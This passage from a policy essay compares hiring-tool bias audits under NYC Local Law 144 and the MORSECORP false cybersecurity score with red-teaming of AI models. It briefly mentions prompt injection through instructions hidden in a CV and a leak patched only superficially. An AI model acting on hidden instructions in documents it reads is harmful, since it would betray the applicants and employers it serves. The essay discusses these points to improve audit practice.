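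*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, notes that the law also lets employers leave out data from certain periods if they disclose this. Suppose a tool selected 20% of men and 10% of women from January to June, then 20% of men and 18% of women from July to December, after an update. With equal numbers of applicants in each half, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.7 for the whole year but 0.9 for the second half. Leaving out the old version may be fair, since the employer no longer uses it, but a reader who misses the disclosure would misjudge how the tool treated that year's applicants.

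An employer's biggest choice comes before any audit, when it decides whether the law applies to its hiring software. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the tool's output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules a conclusion reached another way. If a recruiter says she gives the software's score no more weight than the CV, her employer can decide that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to tell the city or the applicants.

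### 391 employers and 18 audits

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would, looking for audit reports and notices about hiring tools. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The researchers found audits from 18 of the 391 employers, or fewer than 5%. This isn't a compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knew how many used a tool that the law covers. The rate would be 90% if 20 of them did, and 9% if 200 did. A missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or uses one but decided the law doesn't apply. The researchers call this "null compliance".

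Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or an employer that saw a poor result could have changed how recruiters used the score, decided that the tool was no longer covered, and published nothing. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

### The same 32 companies, reviewed twice

New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

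The 17 problems were only potential breaches, because the state's auditors couldn't always tell whether the law applied either. But both teams looked at the same companies, so employers' discretion can't by itself explain why the state found 17 times as many problems as the city. Most of the difference must come from how carefully they looked or what they counted as a problem. If all 17 were real breaches, the city had caught about 6% of them.

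The city had particular trouble with employers that didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Those are the employers an enforcement agency most needs to find. Complaints didn't help much, since the city received only two in two years, and applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. The auditors also made 12 calls to test how the city handled people trying to complain, and staff directed only three of them correctly (*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*).

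DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". The city agreed to adopt most of the audit's 13 recommendations. Law firms and compliance vendors have since predicted tougher enforcement, but they sell help with compliance, and a second audit would be better evidence. The New York City Council has also passed *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders research into how such tools affect employees. The study may reveal harm, but it doesn't change who decides whether a tool needs an audit.

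Similarly, a state audit in September 2026 criticised New York City's government for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest yearly report had documented a record number of tools. That could mean better reporting or more tools, and only an independent inventory could show which.

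### How defence contractors score themselves

About 200,000 companies supply the Pentagon, and many hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings. Since 2017 these contractors have had to follow NIST SP 800-171, a standard with 110 security requirements, from staff training to two-factor login. For eight years the government largely relied on them to report their own compliance, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*.

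A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, depending on how dangerous the gap is. The lowest possible score is −203. A partly met requirement counts as unmet, with two exceptions. The company enters its score in a Pentagon database.

MORSECORP, a software company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score near the top of the range. The dates below come from the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025).

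| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | MORSECORP reports a score of 104 |
| July 2022 | An outside consultant tells the company that its score is −142 |
| January 2023 | The company's head of security files a whistleblower lawsuit |
| March 2023 | The government serves a subpoena |
| June 2023 | MORSECORP corrects its score |
| March 2025 | The company agrees to pay $4.6 million |

A score of 104 means a company has failed at most six requirements. At −142, it has lost 252 points, and since each failed requirement deducts at most five, it must have failed at least 51 of the 110. The gap between the two scores was much too large to come from a few borderline judgments.

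MORSECORP admitted these facts as part of the settlement. It also admitted that until February 2023 it had not fully implemented all the required controls, including some whose absence could let an attacker seriously damage its network or steal defence information. It did not admit knowing in January 2021 that 104 was wrong, and the Department of Justice doesn't explain how the company arrived at that number. The score may have begun as a mistake, but the company left it in the database for 11 months after a consultant gave it a figure of −142 in July 2022. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first to rest on a contractor's failure to update its score promptly.

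The false score came to light through a lawsuit by the head of security, not through the Pentagon's database. He sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. His share was $851,000, or 18.5%.

One case is not enough to tell how common such scores are. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts it as the ninth settlement since the Department of Justice began pursuing cybersecurity fraud in 2021, and the third about this NIST standard. A 2022 review provides better evidence. The Pentagon's inspector general examined ten research contractors and found all of them in violation. If the inspectors had picked them at random, at least 74% of such contractors would probably have been in violation. But a contractor that misses even one requirement is in violation, so most of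 the ten may have scored much closer to 104 than to −142.

### Outside assessors, planned and then suspended

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to confirm that contractors meet requirements they already had. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, describes three CMMC levels.

| Level | Information the contractor holds | Requirements | Planned check | In force in late 2026 |
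|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year | Yes |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | An accredited outside firm every three years if the information is defence-related; otherwise a self-assessment | Self-assessment only |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | Government assessors every three years | No |

At Level 2, the outside assessors would read policies and technical records, interview employees and test selected controls. This assessment would probably have exposed a company with 51 unmet requirements. It was due to become a condition of many contracts on 10 November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July, leaving self-assessments and a limited number of government checks.

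Officials gave the shortage of assessors as one reason for the halt. DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told reporters that more than 100,000 companies needed an outside assessment and only about 100 firms could provide one. GAO had counted 92 approved firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. Assessing 100,000 companies every three years means about 33,000 assessments a year. If each took three people five days, the programme would need roughly 2,300 full-time assessors, three to four times the number GAO counted.

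Redspin, one of the assessment firms, disputes that waits are long. It told ExecutiveGov that booking six to ten months ahead is normal for a programme this size. Both accounts could be right if most contractors hadn't yet tried to book. But GAO found that the Pentagon had never assessed how it would cope with a shortage of assessors. Officials planned to issue waivers, which GAO warned could defeat the programme's purpose if used often.

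The other reason was cost, particularly for small firms. The Pentagon estimated that a first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000, with $31,000 going to the assessors and the rest to preparation, documents and staff time. The Small Business Administration's estimates, which Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports, cover more expenses and come to about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment.

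If those figures are right, about two-thirds of the cost remains without an outside assessor. The suspension therefore saves about a third of the cost for a company that meets all 110 requirements, while a company that only claims to meet them can save nearly all of it. CSIS points out that critics sometimes confuse the price of an assessment with the price of fixing security that contractors should have fixed years ago.

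According to Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026), the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments on CMMC reform. Davies said more than half supported the pause, but she acknowledged that officials still had to work out how to prove that contractors follow the rules. By late October, the reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

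The suspension may not last. Rishikof (2026), in *Rulemaking by Memo*, argues that the courts may not let the Pentagon suspend the programme with a memo. In December, a Florida assessment firm sued, alleging that the department had bypassed public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*). For now, a contractor that posts a false score can still face a case like MORSECORP's. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* suggests that this risk may grow, since self-assessment is now the main check.

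### What went wrong, and whether AI red-teaming is exposed to it

Unclear scope caused opposite problems in the two cases. In New York, employers can decide that the hiring-software law doesn't cover them. In defence, contractors complain that the Pentagon labels sensitive information inconsistently, and large contractors have demanded Level 2 from small suppliers whose work doesn't currently require it. AI companies make similar decisions about scope. At Microsoft, a product team's answers help determine whether specialists test its product, and a signatory of the EU's code decides whether an event was a serious incident or a near miss.

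Making companies declare what they leave out would help. New York could require every large employer to post either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, with the reason. Posting neither would then be a breach in itself, and an inspector could try to disprove a false statement. AI developers could do the same in a scope document like the ones European banks write, listing the models, languages and connected tools they did not test.

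Weak inspection let the problems last. Few job applicants could see that an audit was missing, and the Pentagon couldn't tell from a number in a database that a requirement was unmet. Customers of an AI company are in the same position, because they can't tell when a test never happened. In the Comptroller's method, a second reviewer takes a sample that the first has already cleared and counts what the first one missed. A company could do this at little cost with 30 findings that its red team has marked as fixed, and a regulator could do it with an auditor's reports.

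Another risk is that people count partial work as complete. This is an easy mistake to make, though nobody has shown that MORSECORP reached 104 this way. A contractor that logs activity on its office computers but not on the server with the technical drawings hasn't met the logging requirement, but a busy manager might record it as met. Red-teaming reports are probably more prone to this mistake, because words such as "tested" and "fixed" have no agreed meaning. A developer might call a model tested after trying only English prompts. The online shop could call its leak fixed after blocking the courier story, without changing the lookup tool.

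Under CMMC, a contractor assessing itself at Level 2 may leave some requirements open if it lists them in a plan, but it must close them within 180 days, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*. A red-team report could similarly give each open finding a deadline, though 180 days would be too long for a model that the developer replaces after two months.

Companies also have reasons to report high scores. Contractors compete for work, and an honest firm with a score of 60 may look worse than a careless one with 104. A rough calculation shows how weak the deterrent can be. If full compliance costs $388,600 and a false score costs $4.6 million when someone exposes it, a company that cared only about money would comply only if it expected at least an 8% chance of exposure. Suppose that 10,000 contractors had seriously overstated their scores. Three settlements would then mean that the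 government had penalised 0.03% of them. (The calculation ignores lost contracts and damaged reputations, and a smaller company would probably pay a smaller settlement.)

Higher penalties alone wouldn't solve this. New York can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for repeated violations, which could exceed $500,000 over a year, but an employer has little to fear if the city misses most violations.

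In red-teaming, the incentive can also lead developers to test less. A developer that attacks its model harder will usually find more failures, so its system card may look worse than a competitor's. The comparison would be fairer if system cards reported the number of attempts and the hours of testing as well as the failures. Rules on correcting errors matter too. If a developer learns that its scoring software missed half the successful attacks, the published success rate is wrong, and the developer should correct the system card within days, rather than the 11 months MORSECORP took to correct its score.

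### Where the comparison with red-teaming fails

Defence assessors work from a fixed list of 110 items, so two competent assessors should broadly agree on whether a company requires two-factor login, though they may argue about details. Red-teaming has no such list of possible failures. If outsiders break a model far more often than the developer's own team did, the first test was weak, but that doesn't show anyone misreported it. To prove a false declaration, an auditor would need records that contradict the report, such as logs of successful attacks that the developer left out of it.

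A hiring audit is narrower still, since it consists mainly of calculating ratios from records of past decisions. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes the law's tests as a minimum set and raises concerns about the data's reliability. Repeating those calculations perfectly would not show an auditor how the software responds to an applicant who hides instructions in a CV.

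Results also go out of date faster for AI developers than for defence contractors. A CMMC certificate would have lasted three years, and Davies already criticises "point-in-time assessments" of contractors. AI developers release new models far too often for a three-year certificate to mean much.

The False Claims Act applies only to claims for government money. It could cover an AI company that lies about its tests under a Pentagon contract requiring red-teaming, but not one that puts the same lie in a public system card. California's SB 53 protects employees from retaliation for reporting such lies, but it doesn't offer the kind of financial reward that offset the career risk for MORSECORP's head of security.

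Inspection is easier for the most powerful models because few companies make them. The EU expected 5 to 15 companies to fall under the strictest part of its code, so even a small office could inspect each of them every year, although expert auditors are scarce there too. Companies that build products on those models are much more like the Pentagon's suppliers, in that they are numerous and often small, and most will never be inspected. For them, random checks with a real chance of exposing false claims are more realistic than certifying every company.
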